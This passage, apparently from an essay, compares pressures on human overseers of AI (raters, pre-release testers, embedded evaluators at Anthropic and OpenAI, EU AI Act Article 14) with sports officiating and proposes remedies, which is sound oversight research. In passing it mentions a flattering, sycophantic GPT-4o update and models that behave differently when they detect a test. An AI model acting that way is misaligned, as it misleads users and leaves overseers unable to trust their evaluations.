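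This remedy mainly counters deference to the AI. It takes time, so it could worsen deadline pressure unless the employer also lowers the quota. A compromise is to hide the AI's answer in a random fifth of cases. Comparing those cases with the rest would also show how much the AI's answer sways the overseer.

### Trimmed and median panels

Several raters could score the same output, and the company could drop the extreme scores or use the median. This limits the influence of one rater who is careless or wants a particular model to win. It doesn't help against pressure that all the raters share, such as the same timer or the same employer, because that pressure shifts the middle scores too.

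Trimming also has no effect on the most common type of rating, a choice between two replies. If three raters prefer A and two prefer B, removing one vote from each side still leaves A ahead.

Trimming the highest and lowest scores could do harm in safety testing. Suppose five testers rate a model's safety from 0 to 10 and give it 8, 8, 8, 9 and 2. The ordinary mean is 7, but the trimmed mean and the median are both 8. In figure skating, a score that far from the others would be a reason to suspect the judge, but in AI testing the person who gave the 2 may be the only one who noticed a fault, much as some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update. A panel could reasonably use the median for matters of style, but a very low safety score should lead someone to ask the tester what happened.

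### Reviewing a random sample

Baseball's challenge records leave out the mistakes that nobody disputed. A company that investigates only complaints about its AI overseers will also miss the mistakes that nobody reported. It could instead have a second person review a random sample of decisions, including approvals. That person should not know what the overseer decided, and should have more time than the overseer had.

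A modest sample is enough to measure common mistakes. If an overseer gets 5% of decisions wrong, the error rate estimated from a review of 200 decisions will usually be within 3 percentage points of the truth. But if one agent command in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 200 commands has an 82% chance of containing none. Companies therefore also need to plant known faults, as Anthropic did when it tested its approval prompts.

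Random review can show an employer how a quota affects accuracy, though it can't give a hurried overseer more time. For example, it might show that the error rate doubles when the time per task falls from 30 minutes to 15. Review also gives overseers an audience that checks whether their decisions were right. According to Tetlock's research, this should help most when overseers don't know what the reviewer wants to find.

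### Written criteria

Pressure has less influence when a rule leaves less to judgement. Before setting a launch date, a company could write down which test results would delay the launch. A tester who finds such a result then only has to report it, and doesn't have to argue with a manager about whether it is serious. Written criteria are therefore one of the few remedies that address both status pressure and pressure from launch dates.

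People who oversee AI seem to want such guidance. Faas and colleagues ran four design workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology checked an AI's grading. The participants expressed four needs, including a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment also asked when they should overrule an AI.

Criteria cover only the faults that someone has thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update, so a rule that relied only on its existing tests would have allowed the launch. A rule could also cover testers' concerns that fall outside the criteria, for example by requiring someone outside the product team to investigate them before release. If the developer writes the criteria alone, pressure may affect the criteria instead of the individual decisions.

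### What interface design can and cannot fix

In the grading workshops, many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrated on borderline grades, or chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to check. An interface could support the first two approaches by showing where the AI tends to fail and sorting answers by how close they are to a grade boundary. Choosing easy tests is risky, because they may contain fewer of the mistakes that matter.

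The 2026 study followed overseers for much longer. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Over three months, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. After the first workshop they made six changes to the interface, which the tutors used in the final weeks.

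The tutors disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and colleagues, and not knowing whether their feedback had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing findings with other tutors created a sense of community. But they still doubted that their interventions mattered.

They had good reason to, because the feedback was used to update the model only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before exposing students to a changed assistant. If an overseer's intervention has no effect, no display can show one, so the researchers conclude that the problem was with the oversight arrangement, not the interface.

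The threshold model shows why such doubts matter. Let p again be the probability that an output is faulty, φ the penalty for either kind of mistake, and s the social cost of intervening, which can also include effort. Now let q be the probability that an intervention has any effect. The expected cost of intervening is q(1 − p)φ + (1 − q)pφ + s, while letting the output pass still costs pφ. Intervening is cheaper when:

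p > 1/2 + s / (2qφ)

If s is 0.25φ and every intervention works, the threshold is 0.625. If only half of them work, it rises to 0.75. If a quarter work, it reaches 1 and the overseer never intervenes. Halving the chance that an intervention works therefore raises the threshold as much as doubling the social penalty for intervening. An employer who wants people to speak up should tell them what happened after they did.

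The two successful features also conflict with other remedies. Tutors who pick the conversations they read no longer review a random sample, and they may conform if they see colleagues' findings before forming a view. A better design would assign some conversations at random and reveal colleagues' comments only after a tutor has submitted feedback.

The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how much the new features helped. It also provides little evidence about pressure, because the tutors found the work mostly tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way.

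### Who appoints and pays the overseer

Sport's use of salaried referees and neutral umpires suggests two protections against status pressure: secure pay, and appointment by someone with no stake in the result. For raters, secure pay could mean an hourly wage that doesn't depend on agreeing with others. For people who test models before release, it matters more who can appoint or remove them.

In late 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access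 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
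|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each staff member |
| Who hosts | Anthropic, with its own equipment | OpenAI, for four months | OpenAI, with its own devices, for six weeks |
| Who may redact | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
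| Other limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

None of these evaluators is as independent as a neutral cricket umpire, because the developer invited them all and can decline to invite them again. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

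This is a weakness, but "cannot" is too strong. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would not have published that. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot check it.

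Apollo and Transluce have some protection against this problem. Both can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

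Access to employees is more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

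The approval rule may be meant to protect confidential information, but it also means that employees who want to tell an outsider about a rushed test must expect their employer to find out. After the dismissals in October, that could discourage even an employee who has broken no rule.

Money is less of a concern for Transluce, which accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But evaluators also depend on access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. An evaluator that hopes for better access next year has some reason to soften its criticism now, even without a fee.

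Longer appointments would reduce this dependence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements. Regular reports would also make the timing of findings depend less on the launch date. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security hole, but without a fixed limit it could also postpone bad news until after a launch.

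Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. The comparison would be closer if a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a fee on all developers. A developer could still object to a particular person on security grounds, but it couldn't remove the whole team.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with whether a person is able to oversee a system, and says little about the pressures on that person. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to:

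- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could be read to include enough time, but neither article limits the overseer's workload or requires their pay to be independent of the result.

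These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to delay them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management.

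The amendments seem to have changed when the oversight duties apply, but not what they require. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight duties for Annex III systems are unchanged. This is consistent with the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), which states that the amendments maintain the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only gave itself more time.

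Article 14 does include one remedy familiar from sport. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

A second person catches more false matches when the two people work separately. Suppose each person working alone would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person sees the first one's confirmation, follows it half the time and otherwise judges independently, both will confirm 12%. The true benefit of working separately is probably smaller than this suggests, because a blurred photograph could still mislead both people.

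Many of the overseers discussed here fall outside Article 14. It covers people who check a list of job candidates, and Faas and colleagues note that it may cover those who check an AI's grading of students. It generally doesn't cover contractors who rate chatbot answers, programmers who approve an agent's commands, or people who test a general-purpose model before release.

### Challenges without an opposing team

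In tennis and baseball, each side watches for mistakes that hurt it. AI oversight often has nobody to do this. A user who receives a flattering answer may enjoy it, and a programmer may never learn that an agent's code ignores refunds. Where people can complain, their complaints often cover only one kind of mistake. A rejected job applicant might challenge the decision, but one whom the AI wrongly favoured will not.

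Allowing challenges from only one side could make bias worse. If a product team can appeal whenever a tester blocks a release, but nobody appeals when a tester approves a faulty model, then testers risk public correction only when they block. They could then become more reluctant to block a release, much as tennis officials became more reluctant to call close balls out under Hawk-Eye.

A company could fill the role of an opponent by paying someone to argue against each major release and giving them the right to demand a second review. That person would also need protection from the company. Overseers can also have a right of appeal, as Transluce does when OpenAI refuses it access. This right is probably more useful against status pressure than a right of appeal for the people whose work they check.

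### Other limits of the comparison

In sport, the rules and often video show whether an official was right. Nobody can prove that a reply was "appropriately warm", so researchers cannot find bias in such ratings by counting mistakes. They can still measure the effect of pressure by assigning it to raters at random. If raters with a timer choose the more confident answer ten percentage points more often than raters without one, the timer caused the difference, regardless of which answer is better.

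The number of decisions also limits what a company can copy. Football referees rarely go to the monitor, so visits of a few minutes each add little time to a match. A user whose agent makes 300 requests in a day would spend five hours reviewing them at one minute each. Remedies that slow down each decision therefore suit only the small share of requests that could do serious harm, and the user needs another way to identify those.

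A replay works because the foul is visible once someone looks at the right moment from the right angle. A fault in an AI's work may be an omission, such as a case the code doesn't handle, and a second reading may not reveal it. Some faults appear only across thousands of conversations. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A camera can record a foul that a footballer hides from the referee, but a recording of a model behaving well in a test doesn't show what it would have done elsewhere. For this reason, Apollo's assessment also covers how OpenAI's models behave when the company's own staff use them.
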